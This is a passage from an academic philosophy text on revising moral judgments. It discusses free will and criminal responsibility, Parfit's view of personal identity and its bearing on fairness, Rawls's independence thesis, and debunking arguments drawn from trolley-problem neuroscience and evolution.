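Greene and Cohen's main thought experiment concerns "Mr Puppet", whom scientists have designed to become a criminal by choosing his genes and arranging his upbringing. They argue that if we would not hold him responsible because forces beyond his control caused his crime, then we should not hold anyone responsible, since forces beyond our control cause everything we do. According to the notes for Pomona College's course *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), they seem to have no other way of showing that people are incompatibilists at heart. The thought experiment is weak evidence for this, because people may excuse Mr Puppet on the grounds that somebody else planned his life, which is not true of most criminals. Others reject Greene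 and Cohen's view of the law. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, for example, is sceptical of any revolution in criminal law and denies that free will is the foundation of criminal responsibility.

If someone does give up desert, she has to recheck other judgments. Retributivists can explain why the state must not punish an innocent person even when doing so would deter crime: he doesn't deserve it. She needs another explanation, perhaps that the state must not use people merely as tools. The quarantine analogy also implies that we may lock up a man who is likely to kill but has done nothing yet, because we quarantine people before they infect anyone. Few of us would accept that. She can appeal to a right to liberty that only serious and well-proven dangers outweigh, but then she has to say how serious and how well-proven. These problems don't refute Pereboom, but they mean that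 she would have to revise more than her belief in desert.

### Keeping the word and changing what it means

Manuel Vargas proposes a third response, called revisionism, in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He distinguishes what our concept of responsibility is from what it should be. He thinks our ordinary concept requires that people be able to choose in a way determinism would rule out. But he sees no good reason to keep that requirement, because holding people responsible has a purpose that doesn't depend on it. Praising and blaming one another makes us better at noticing moral reasons and acting on them. A person who can respond to such reasons may be responsible in this revised sense, even if earlier events determined how she responds.

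Past discoveries have led people to revise some concepts and abandon others. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and when physicists split atoms they dropped indivisibility from the concept and kept the atoms. Europeans who stopped believing in pacts with the devil concluded that there were no witches, rather than that witches were ordinary women. If determinism were shown, people would have to decide whether to revise their concept of responsibility, as with atoms, or conclude that nobody is responsible for anything, as with witches. That decision would also determine whether the discovery changed their ontology or whether they had only learned something new about choices they already recognised.

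Van Inwagen and Vargas would both still call people responsible, but for different reasons. Van Inwagen would conclude that he had been mistaken about what responsibility requires. Vargas thinks ordinary people may be right about what their concept of responsibility requires, but should change the concept anyway.

Critics can object that revisionism changes the subject. A murder victim's relatives who want the killer to get what he deserves do not want an assurance that blame makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. Vargas argues that a wrongdoer can deserve blame under the rules of a practice that is justified as a whole, but Pereboom would say that this is not the desert people had in mind. The two agree about much of what we should do, but they could disagree about blaming a dying man whom blame can no longer improve. On Vargas's view he may still deserve it under the rules, whereas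 Pereboom would deny that he deserves it in the basic sense.

### How to choose

When William Dunlop confessed to murder, people changed their minds about whether he should stand trial, but they could keep their beliefs about guilt, evidence and punishment and use them to decide how to amend the rule against double jeopardy. But if determinism is true and incompatibilism might be, every judgment that someone is responsible comes into question at once, whether it concerns a thief, a drunk driver or a friend who deserves thanks. Using any of these judgments as a fixed point for testing incompatibilism would assume what the incompatibilist denies. Having thousands of them doesn't help if they all rest on the assumption that people are free in the required way, because they then amount to one piece of evidence.

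Daniels's requirement that background theories have support of their own favours incompatibilism to some extent. The Consequence Argument meets it because its premises are about the past, the laws of nature and what people are able to do, not about who is to blame. The further claim that people who could not have done otherwise are not responsible is a moral one and has less independent support.

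Compatibilists also get some independent support from the excuses we accept. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that we stop resenting a person for particular reasons, such as that she didn't know, somebody pushed her, or she is a small child or severely ill. He argued that determinism does not imply that any of these is true of everyone. An incompatibilist has to say that the excuses we accept have something deeper in common, such as a lack of ultimate control, that would apply to everyone if determinism is true. To decide who is right, a reasoner can ask which account better explains the difficult excuses, such as those of people who commit crimes after terrible childhoods. This requires only comparative judgments about responsibility. The reasoner can agree that a terrible childhood excuses a person more than an easy one does without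 deciding whether anyone is fully to blame.

She should also consider what would happen if she were wrong. If she keeps believing in desert but nobody deserves anything, she may approve of making people suffer for no good reason. If she gives up the belief but people do deserve things, some wrongdoers will escape suffering they deserve, and some good people will go without credit. Many would find the first mistake worse, at least for severe punishments. That would be a reason to require more certainty before imprisoning someone as retribution than before thanking a friend.

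She also doesn't need to accept or reject the first claim as a whole. "People are often responsible" may mean that their actions express who they are, that others may demand an explanation or apology from them, or that they deserve to suffer for their wrongs. Determinism threatens the last of these much more than the first. Van Inwagen's plan might therefore be right about when we can demand an apology, even if Pereboom is right about prisons.

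### What people revise in experiments

In 2005 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues told participants about a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and predicts, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at a particular time. Hall does rob the bank, and 83 per cent of participants said he was morally blameworthy. This suggests that most people are compatibilists. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that the details of the story mattered. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including each decision, so every decision has to happen as it does. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students said our universe is more like B.

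They asked one group whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. They told another group that a man in Universe A, Bill, burns his wife and three children to death so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said that he was fully morally responsible. When they shortened the story to a single sentence, in case people had lost track of the details, 50 per cent still gave the compatibilist answer.

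Nichols and Knobe thought that emotion explained much of the difference, so they compared two concrete crimes. They asked whether a man who stalks and rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, and whether a man who cheats on his taxes could be. When the men lived in Universe A, a clear majority said yes about the rapist, but most said no about the tax cheat. When they lived in Universe B, most people said yes about both. Describing a specific crime was therefore not enough to make people give compatibilist answers.

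The students in these studies all attended one American university, but Shaun Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, reports that people in a range of cultures reject determinism and are similarly torn about whether it would undermine responsibility.

Universe A was a different universe from ours, however. Adina Roskies and Nichols (2008) compared stories about determinism in another universe and in our own. According to the overview *Can Neuroscience Change The Law?*, people gave incompatibilist answers about the other universe and compatibilist answers about ours. The overview uses this result against Greene and Cohen, since it suggests that people would still hold each other responsible even if neuroscientists convinced them of determinism.

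This pattern may be consistent, even though it looks inconsistent. Many philosophers think that "water" refers to whatever liquid actually fills our lakes and rivers. Since that liquid is H₂O, a different liquid on another planet isn't water, even if it looks and tastes the same. But if our own lakes had turned out to contain that other liquid, it would have been water. "Responsible" may work in a similar way. If our choices are undetermined, people elsewhere whose choices are determined lack what we call responsibility, but if ours turn out to be determined, the word has applied to determined choices all along. This would also give van Inwagen a better answer to Fischer, because the discovery that our choices are determined would then be relevant to what the word refers to.

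Other psychologists tried to change people's beliefs about free will to see whether their views of punishment would change too. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, began with an online survey of 244 Americans. Those who believed more strongly in free will supported retributive punishment more (standardised coefficient 0.24, or 0.16 after controlling for politics, religion and other factors), but did not support consequentialist punishment more. In three further studies, participants recommended a sentence for a hypothetical offender. In two of these, the offender had beaten someone to death and then undergone a nearly perfect rehabilitation treatment, which left little reason to imprison him except retribution. The scale ran from 1 (no prison after treatment) to 7 (life without parole).

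| Participants | Comparison | Mean recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 46 students | A passage against free will, or a neutral one | 2.91 against 3.96 |
| 88 students | Articles on the neuroscience of action, or on other science | 3.10 against 3.83 |
| 68 students | First and last day of a neuroscience course | 3.41, then 2.91 |
| | First and last day of a geography course | 3.32, then 3.08 |

In the first of these, one group gave roughly five years in prison and the other roughly ten. In the second, the articles did not mention free will, and participants who read about neuroscience also blamed the offender less, which statistically accounted for their lighter sentences. The third is much weaker evidence because, although the drop was significant only among the neuroscience students, the difference between the two courses was far from significant (p = .64).

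A later meta-analysis, *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), casts doubt on these results. It combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts, statements and videos against free will weakened belief in it by about 0.29 standard deviations and strengthened belief in determinism by 0.17. In the nine experiments that measured punishment, participants were only 0.15 standard deviations less punitive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 less punitive to 0.07 more. Small studies tended to find effects that large ones did not, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to zero. The researchers caution that the correction is unreliable with so few studies.

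This undermines Shariff and colleagues' suggestion that even a little exposure to neuroscience would make judges and jurors more lenient. It does not show that punishment is independent of belief in free will. If a text changes a belief only slightly, any effect on punishment would be smaller still and hard to detect in nine experiments.

### From what people revise to what they should revise

Nichols and Knobe came closest to asking people to use the method. In a pilot study, they gave 19 participants both the abstract question and the story about Bill, told them that people's usual answers contradict each other, and asked which answer they would keep. Ten kept the view that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the view that Bill is. The sample is too small to conclude much about people in general, but learning of the conflict did not lead these participants to the same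 answer.

A large majority would not have settled the matter either, because most people might choose badly. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* says that folk intuitions "need not fully constrain our theorizing". Nobody in these experiments considered the Consequence Argument, Frankfurt's case or Pereboom's account of life without desert, which a person seeking a wide equilibrium would want to examine. Readers of an essay against free will may also become more lenient because the essay was persuasive, even if its arguments were bad.

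Experiments can still affect how much weight a judgment deserves. Rawls excluded judgments made in anger, and Nichols and Knobe take seriously the possibility that anger distorts the verdict on Bill. They cite a study in which people who had watched a film of a bully beating a teenager then held unrelated people more responsible for negligence. If anger works in the same way on readers of Bill's story, their confidence that he is responsible should count for less. But Nichols and Knobe also discuss the possibility that emotion is part of how people competently judge responsibility, since people with impaired emotional capacities sometimes make bizarre moral judgments. They think their own data favour the first explanation but do not settle the question. They add that even if emotion does bias the judgment, the compatibilist answer could be correct, because a biased process can reach a true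 conclusion.

Experiments also bear on whether people could live with a revision. If Roskies and Nichols's result holds up, the public might go on demanding retribution even after a legislature abolished it because of a discovery about brains. For someone who thinks a morality should be one people can live by, that counts against abolition, though not decisively, since people have given up other punishments that once seemed natural. In a more informative experiment, researchers would persuade people that determinism is true of our world, present the best arguments for each way of resolving the conflict with responsibility, and then ask them about responsibility again some weeks later.

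## Should a theory of what persons are change our moral principles?

The argument for rationing care by age assumed that a woman is the same person at thirty and at eighty, and that this matters enough to settle what is fair. So someone who changes her mind about what makes a person the same over time seems to have a reason to re-examine her principles. Rawls denied this. Daniels thought that moral theories do depend on a theory of the person, though not on one that metaphysicians could work out by themselves beforehand.

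### Persons and nations

The dispute began with the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who distinguished two views of personal identity in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). On the Simple View, being the same person over time is a further fact beyond any continuity of body or mind, and someone in the future is either wholly you or not you at all, however much he resembles you. On the Complex View, which Parfit accepted and later called reductionism, being the same person just consists in these continuities.

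Parfit compares persons with nations. If we know exactly how far the people and political system of England survived the Norman Conquest, there is nothing left to find out about whether the nation itself survived. For persons, the important links are psychological, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the later act. Parfit calls the holding of such direct links *connectedness*, and it comes in degrees. A woman of eighty usually has far more of these links to herself at seventy-nine than to herself at thirty.

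Parfit supports the Complex View with an imaginary series of operations. In the first, surgeons replace a few of your cells with exact copies. In each later operation they replace more cells with less accurate copies, until in the last nothing of your body or mind remains. You would survive the first operation but not the last. The Simple View implies that somewhere in between, replacing one more cell makes the difference between you and someone else, which is hard to believe.

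Evidence could also have counted against the Complex View. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a Japanese woman who seems to remember living as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, and who tells archaeologists where to dig for the warrior's bracelet. If many such memories proved accurate, we would have some reason to believe in souls, or something like them, that pass from one body to another. Parfit thinks we have no good evidence of this kind. Someone who stops believing in souls because this evidence is missing changes her ontology but still believes in persons, just as someone who thinks that a nation is only its associated citizens still believes in nations.

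### From metaphysics to desert and promises

Parfit doesn't think that the Complex View entails any moral principle. He argues that some moral claims are more plausible if it is true than they would be on the Simple View, and he relies on two assumptions to show this:

- *Degree.* When a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less.
- *Depth.* When a morally important fact turns out to involve less than we thought, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less, even where it holds to the highest degree.

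Most people already accept something like the assumption about degree when they think about families, because they believe they owe more to a sister than to a distant cousin.

Suppose the police arrest a man for a crime he committed decades ago, and he now has little connection to the man who committed it. By the assumption about degree, he may deserve less punishment, or perhaps none. Parfit compares him to a sane accomplice, who deserves punishment in proportion to his part in the crime. Parfit's later example is a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. We might still detain such a man if he were dangerous, since that depends on what he is like now. By the assumption about depth, desert would matter somewhat less even for a man caught on the day of his crime.

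In Parfit's example about promises, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks. Normally the person to whom we made a promise can release us from it. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband is only his "later self", who cannot release her. She can feel this without thinking that her husband's judgment is clouded, as it would be if he had asked her to withhold cigarettes and was now begging for them.

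### Fairness could apply more widely or count for less

The consequences for fairness are harder to work out. Most of us think it can be right to put a child through some hardship for his own greater good as an adult, but unfair to do it for the sake of a stranger who would gain as much. This difference depends on the child and the adult being the same person. If little connects them, we might conclude that the hardship is unfair in both cases. Parfit calls this a change in the *scope* of fairness, which would then apply within lives as well as between them. But we might instead conclude that the divisions between lives are less deep than we thought, so it matters less who bears a burden and who benefits. This would reduce the *weight* of fairness, bringing us closer to utilitarians, who give it no weight of its own.

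Parfit also considers two people who are both suffering, when we can help only one of them. Call them Ann and Ben. We would relieve more suffering by helping Ben, but Ann has suffered much more in the past. If her worst years are long ago and little connects her with them, the three positions compare as follows:

| Position on fairness | Hardship for the child's own later good | Same hardship for a stranger's good | Ann or Ben |
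|---|---|---|---|
| It applies between whole lives | Not unfair | Unfair | Ann, if the gap in past suffering is large enough |
| It also applies between weakly connected parts of a life | Unfair | Unfair | Ben, because an earlier self did the suffering |
| It has no weight | Right if the benefit is greater | Right if the benefit is greater | Ben |

Wider scope and less weight therefore give opposite verdicts about the child but the same verdict about Ann and Ben.

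Parfit thinks the loss of weight would be the stronger effect, and that the Complex View therefore favours utilitarianism overall. He says we would rarely demand fair shares between successive selves, and points out that scope becomes irrelevant if fairness has no weight. But he doesn't spell out why such demands would be rare. If the Complex View leads someone to give fairness only slightly less weight while applying it to many more cases, she may become less utilitarian.

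Parfit has a more detailed argument against the rule that we may not balance one person's losses against another's gains. He accepts that benefits to Ben cannot *compensate* Ann for her burden, because only a benefit to Ann could do that. This is easily confused with the claim that benefits to Ben cannot *outweigh* Ann's burden, which a utilitarian can deny, since one thing can outweigh another whoever gains or loses. People who accept the rule usually base it partly on the truth about compensation. Parfit argues that if personal identity is less deep, that truth matters less and gives the rule less support.

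Someone might object that the Complex View weakens the unity of each life without bringing different lives any closer together. Parfit replies with an analogy to other animals. If we stop believing that being a person is some special fact beyond rationality and similar traits, we no longer believe in one of the differences between us and other animals. The boundary between us and them is then less deep, even though we haven't discovered that we are more like them than we thought.

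### Rawls's independence thesis

In *The Independence of Moral Theory*, his 1974 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Rawls (1975) argues that philosophers can pursue moral theory without first settling questions about meaning, knowledge or the mind, much as mathematicians made progress before anybody had settled what numbers are. He uses "moral theory" for the study of the leading moral conceptions, such as the utilitarian and the Kantian, including their structure and how well they fit our considered judgments.

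Rawls argues that conclusions about personal identity give no grounds for favouring one leading moral conception over another. Each can use a criterion of identity based on ordinary continuities. A Kantian needs people whose commitments hold together over long stretches of life, whereas a classical utilitarian can make do with weaker connections, but neither needs a soul or any further fact beyond those continuities.

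Rawls adds that the strength of the connections depends partly on the society people live in and on the moral conception it follows. People whose upbringing and institutions encourage them to make long plans and to answer for what they did years ago will become more closely connected to their past and future selves. So a utilitarian cannot cite weak connections as evidence for utilitarianism, because a society that followed a Kantian conception might strengthen them.

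Rawls had himself drawn moral conclusions from what persons are, which complicates his position. In *A Theory of Justice* he objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and says that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on its nature. Parfit was challenging this argument, and he concedes in a note that the Complex View doesn't seem to weaken Rawls's other main argument, about what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Rawls could reply that people are distinct whatever their identity consists in. Parfit would agree, but he is asking how much the distinction matters.

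### Did Rawls need a theory of persons after all?

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thought that even the argument from choice is not neutral about what persons are. In *Moral Independence and the Original Position* (1979), he argued that Rawls's independence thesis conflicts with his case for his own principles. The people who choose principles reject utilitarianism partly because it might require them to accept much worse lives for the benefit of others, and they must not agree to something they couldn't bring themselves to honour. They choose once, for life, so this reasoning seems to assume that they will still be there, in the full sense, when the principles require sacrifices decades later. In *Moral Independence Revisited* (2023), Scheffler recalls that Rawls credited the 1979 paper with a role in the development of his views, which puzzled many readers.

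Piper argues in *Personal Continuity and Instrumental Rationality in Rawls' Theory of Justice* that if Rawls can do without the assumption, he is right that personal identity is irrelevant, but he must then justify his principles through a modified wide reflective equilibrium. He could no longer rely on the prudence of people who expect to live with the results.

Scheffler (1982), in *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person*, also points out that Rawls seems to answer only half of Parfit's argument. Rawls takes Parfit to claim that the short duration of some mental connections favours utilitarianism. Rawls's reply about institutions answers that claim. But even if a society made everyone's life as closely connected as a human life can be, the Complex View would still be true of its members, and by the assumption about depth, their identity would still matter less than they had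 believed.

However, Scheffler thinks that Parfit can at most weaken our attachment to theories that compete with utilitarianism, and that Parfit intended no more. To rule them out, the Complex View would have to deny that persons exist over time in any sense, which would rule out every moral theory, including utilitarianism. Stephen Darwall, who commented on the lecture, summarises this argument in *Scheffler on Morality and Ideals of the Person*.

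Rawls later gave a different reason for keeping metaphysics out. In his 1985 essay *Justice as Fairness*, he says that the public conception of justice in a constitutional democracy should be as independent as possible of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines. This is compatible with Parfit being right. A citizen could believe that the Complex View makes inequality matter less and still refuse to build a constitution on it, because many of her fellow citizens reject it. She would then consider the view when reflecting on her own values, but not when looking with other citizens for principles they can share.

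### Is "less deep" the same as "less important"?

Daniels attacked the assumption about depth directly. He argued, as Scheffler reports, that when we move from the Simple View to the Complex View, we learn that we had misidentified what the important thing is, not that the unity of a life is less important than we thought. Similarly, someone who once thought of friendship as a mysterious bond between souls may later decide that it is only affection, shared history and a readiness to help, but she has no obvious reason to value her friends less.

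But some attitudes weaken in the way Parfit describes. He mentions people who dislike all Jews because they take Jewishness to be a special, deep property that every Jew has equally. If they stop believing in such a property, they may dislike typical Jews less and untypical ones not at all. These people disliked Jews partly because of this supposed property, whereas the friend had other reasons to care about friendship. So before someone revises her views about fairness, she should ask whether they relied on the Simple View. If she objected to sacrificing Ann for Ben because she thought each of them had a separate soul, she has lost a reason, but not if she objected because Ann would suffer and get nothing in return.

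### When does a theory of persons give independent support?

Noggle (2001), in *From the Nature of Persons to the Structure of Morality*, offers a way to state what the disagreement is about. He observes that philosophers often criticise a moral theory by appealing to facts about persons even though the theory asserts nothing about persons. Such critics need a *linking principle*, which says how the plausibility of a moral theory depends on the truth about what we are. It can take a conditional or an unconditional form:

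- *Conditional.* If a moral theory reflects some claim about persons, it loses credibility if that claim is false.
- *Unconditional.* A moral theory also loses credibility if it fails to reflect certain truths about persons.

The conditional form is modest, and a theory's defenders can usually avoid it by denying that the theory reflects any claim about what persons are. Rawls later denied that his theory rested on a metaphysical picture of the self. Scheffler (1979) objects that such a denial doesn't fit Rawls's argument from choice. A critic who accepts the unconditional form can rule out this reply, but she has to defend a much stronger assumption.

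Noggle suggests that a linking principle could be part of a wide reflective equilibrium. In that case, we have to check both the theory of persons and the principle that links it to morality against Daniels's independence constraint. The Complex View does well on this test. We don't need moral beliefs to see the difficulty about the operations, or to know that archaeologists haven't confirmed anyone's memories of the Bronze Age. Parfit's assumption about depth is a moral claim and needs its own support, and the examples of friendship and antisemitism support different conclusions.

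In *Moral theory and the plasticity of persons*, Daniels (1979) rejects the old view that we must know what human nature is before we can tell which moral theory is right. Some Marxists agree that we would need such knowledge, but deny that people have a fixed nature and conclude that no moral theory could be universal. Daniels agrees with them that we cannot abstract a fixed nature from its social setting. But he thinks we can still choose a theory of the person by considering everything relevant, including moral considerations, and that this may avoid the Marxists' relativism.

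Daniels's proposal makes it harder to meet his own constraint, because someone may adopt a theory of persons merely to suit her judgments about fair shares. The theory can still support her principles about fair shares if she also bases it on other things, such as her judgments about when an old promise still binds someone, or psychologists' findings about how people think of their past and future selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Daniels for the related point that our view of personal identity may inform our view of Rawls's imagined choice. Daniels therefore treats a theory of persons as an input that reflection may also revise, whereas Rawls in 1975 thought that such a theory did not help us choose between the leading moral conceptions.

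People who share the method can disagree about this because the claim that a background theory bears on a principle is itself a belief that each of them accepts or rejects. The woman who was considering age rationing could accept the Complex View and still reach any of three conclusions. If she thinks identity matters less when it holds to a lesser degree, and she extends fairness to parts of lives, she may decide that the scheme wrongs people of eighty, because benefits to their distant younger selves can't compensate them. If she gives fairness less weight, she will ask mainly where the money does the most good. If she agrees with Daniels that "less deep" doesn't mean "less important", she can keep the scheme and the principle behind it.

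## What if science explains away the moral judgments themselves?

Some discoveries are about our judgments rather than the things we judge. The woman considering age rationing might learn from psychologists why the scheme strikes her as unfair. This would not change the facts of the case or contradict her principles, but it might change how much she should trust a judgment she has been using as evidence. A *debunking argument* tries to show that a judgment deserves less trust because of what caused it. The best-known recent debunking arguments came from a brain-imaging study of people thinking about runaway trolleys.

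### Sixty dilemmas in a brain scanner

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* case, you can save them by turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, you can save them only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would turn the trolley but wouldn't push the stranger, though each act kills one person and saves five.

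Philosophers have struggled to find a principle behind these answers. The principle that it is wrong to use a person merely as a means might explain why you shouldn't use the stranger's body to stop the trolley. But it doesn't fit people's answers when the side track loops back towards the five, so that turning the trolley saves them only because it hits a man on the loop. Most people still approve of turning it, although you would be using him too.

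In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene et al. (2001) suspected that people answer differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes more emotion than the thought of throwing a switch. They tested this with 60 dilemmas. Some were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders sorted the moral ones into "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case or stealing one person's organs to give to five others, and "impersonal" ones, such as the switch case or keeping the money in a lost wallet. In each of two experiments, nine people judged all 60 dilemmas in a scanner.

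Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in areas linked with working memory. The second experiment also measured response times. The researchers expected people to be slower to approve of a personal violation because they would first have to overcome an emotional response, much as people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. People did take longer to approve than to disapprove in the personal dilemmas, while the other dilemmas showed no significant difference. Greene et al. called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and did not claim to have shown that any judgment was right or wrong.

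### Singer's argument

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They evolved quick emotional responses to this kind of violence, but not to killing by switching a train to another track, which nobody could do then. On this account, pushing the stranger seems worse because people could kill in that way a million years ago. Singer thinks that this has no moral importance. He concludes that there is probably no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and that we should both turn the trolley and push the stranger.

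He also sees little point in building a moral theory to match our considered judgments if many of them are evolved responses to the conditions our ancestors lived in. He accepts that a sufficiently wide reflective equilibrium could take this criticism into account, but he thinks the method would then be nearly empty.

Folke Tersman (2007) found a gap in the argument. In *Fresh Air?*, he points out that "explaining a belief" can mean explaining why someone holds it or explaining why it is true. If someone believes that the earth is round, her schooling may explain why she believes it, while physics explains why the earth is round. Singer explains why people believe that pushing is worse, but something else might still make it worse, such as the use of a person as a means. Nobody who defends the distinction thinks that it matters how long ago a way of killing became possible.

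Tersman then gives what he considers a better version of the argument. We treat observations as evidence because the best explanation of why we make them usually assumes that they are true. His example of how this can fail is the case of the murdered Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Palme's widow picked out Christer Pettersson at a line-up, and a court convicted him mainly on her testimony. But somebody had told her beforehand that the suspect was a homeless alcoholic, and the other men in the line-up were police officers. She might have picked Pettersson even if he was innocent, so the appeal court acquitted him. Similarly, if an evolved aversion would make pushing seem worse whether or not it is worse, the fact that it seems worse is no evidence that it is.

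A debunked judgment may still be true. Suppose someone initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that pushing is worse than turning the switch. She believes that pushing would seem worse to her with probability 0.9 if it were worse, and 0.3 if it were not. When it does seem worse, she should raise her probability to 0.75. If she then learns that it would have seemed worse with probability 0.9 whether or not it was worse, she should return to 0.5. The finding removes the support that her reaction gave, but gives no reason to think that pushing is as acceptable as turning the switch.

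### How the evidence has fared

Singer relied heavily on the reaction times. He thought the people who would push the stranger had felt the same aversion as everyone else and then reasoned their way past it. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the times dilemma by dilemma and found that the effect came from a few personal dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the proposed act. Without these dilemmas, the effect disappeared.

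Some of the imaging results were also less secure than they seemed. One of the working-memory areas did not show the same difference in the second experiment, and the researchers called their division into personal and impersonal dilemmas a "first cut". A larger body of work has since replaced that division. Greene came to think that people respond to two features of the footbridge case, that the stranger's death is a means of saving the five and that the agent uses the force of his own muscles. Many philosophers consider the first feature morally relevant, so this finding helps Singer less than the original one did.

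The general idea that automatic responses and deliberate reasoning can compete has better support. In a later imaging study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene et al. (2004) examined difficult cases, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find and kill a whole group, including the baby. When a personal violation would produce the best outcome, people drew on brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and control. But in 2012 Guy Kahane and colleagues included cases in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as telling a white lie to prevent harm. They concluded that the earlier differences in brain activity reflected how intuitive an answer was, rather than whether it was utilitarian.

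Deliberation does not always favour saving the larger number either. Sackris and Dale (2024) report in *Some Socratic Modesty* that their students usually approve of turning the trolley, but become less sure after reading John Taurek's 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?*. Taurek asks whether we would expect the one person to give up his life for five strangers. If not, it is unclear why a bystander may sacrifice it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had made the trolley cases famous and approved of turning the trolley, changed her mind in 2008 for a similar reason.

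We also don't know that emotion makes moral judgment worse. Tersman suggests that people may need empathy to notice whose interests are at stake. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* (Greene and Young, 2020) describes research in which imprisoned psychopaths showed weaker brain responses to signs of distress. Few people would think this makes them better judges of how to treat others. Tersman accepts that strong emotions may make some judgments harder to question, but thinks this gives only weak grounds for calling those judgments unreliable.

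The trolley experiments support the claim that quick, often emotional responses influence some moral judgments. They do not show that those judgments are mistaken, or that people who disagree with them have reasoned better.

### Greene's wider equilibrium

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, defends a revised argument. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick and often emotional responses, and a manual mode, which is slow, conscious reasoning. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, distinguishes two ways Greene thinks this kind of knowledge about the mind can affect ethics.

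The direct way is to find out what a judgment responds to and ask whether it should respond to that. Greene's example is incest. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people quickly said this was wrong. When they found that their reasons did not fit the story, many said they just knew it was wrong. In Greene's version, siblings who grew up apart fall in love and take precautions against pregnancy. Greene says our aversion to incest evolved to prevent birth defects, so we should not condemn the couple if that risk is absent and we have no other reason to.

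Lott objects that this argument doesn't need evolution. Wherever our aversion came from, we may condemn the relationship if we can identify something bad about it, and we should stop condemning it if we can't. This would be right if a judgment counted only when the person had a further reason for it. But for a modest foundationalist, a considered judgment has some weight of its own. Someone who says "I can't explain it, but it seems wrong to me" has therefore offered a little evidence, which an account of the aversion's origin may cancel. The origin of a judgment matters most when nothing else supports it.

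The other way is more general. Greene argues that automatic responses work well only when experience has shaped them, through our own trial and error, our culture or our evolution. An experienced driver can brake without thinking, but it would be a miracle if a beginner could. Greene infers what he calls the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, that for unfamiliar moral problems we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning. He suggests that a problem is likely to be unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about it without disagreeing about the non-moral facts. He thinks the principle favours judging by consequences in the trolley cases, and for problems such as climate change and global poverty.

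Greene's principle fits awkwardly with Singer's evolutionary story. According to Singer, our ancestors had long experience of pushing and hitting and none of switching trains. If experience makes automatic responses trustworthy, our response to pushing should be the more reliable one. Greene can answer that pushing is familiar but pushing someone to save five others is not, since pushing almost never has that effect. That seems plausible, but it means that whether a situation counts as unfamiliar depends heavily on how we describe it. *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* raises a related objection, that Greene partly misunderstands what his own principle implies in practice.

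So a reasoner should also take into account what scientists know about how she makes moral judgments. Some writers call this "double-wide" reflective equilibrium. Whether it goes beyond Daniels's version depends on how one reads Daniels. Singer thinks the wide version admits any grounds for objecting to a judgment, in which case Daniels already allowed for Greene's addition. Tersman thinks Daniels excluded purely empirical theories from the background theories because Daniels believed that including them would reduce morality to something non-moral. On Tersman's reading, the background theories are abstract moral claims, so they don't include the evolutionary story about pushing.

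The strict reading matters less than it might seem, because neither Singer nor Greene relies on purely empirical claims. The No Cognitive Miracles Principle is about how we *ought* to reach moral judgments, and someone could accept it as a background theory. A clearer difference is that background theories in Daniels's account mostly count for or against principles, while Greene's findings reduce the weight of a whole group of judgments before anyone compares them with a principle.

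### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Greene's proposal depends on people having other judgments that they can trust more. The philosopher Sharon Street questions whether they do. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins with judgments shared across many cultures, for instance that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should return favours, and that someone who deliberately harms us deserves punishment. People could have made the opposite judgments, but creatures who thought it good to harm their children and reward their enemies would have left few descendants.

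Street suggests that evolution shaped these judgments indirectly, by giving our ancestors simpler tendencies, like those of other animals, to feel that some situation called for some response. These tendencies then influenced the judgments people formed once they could speak and reflect. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, our moral views would probably be very different. She presents all this as speculation, but thinks its outlines are secure enough to explore what would follow.

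Street argues against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have on reflection. Realists must say how evolution's influence on our values relates to these independent truths. If they say there is no relation, then our judgments could be true only by luck. Trusting them would be like sailing for Bermuda and letting wind and tide set the course.

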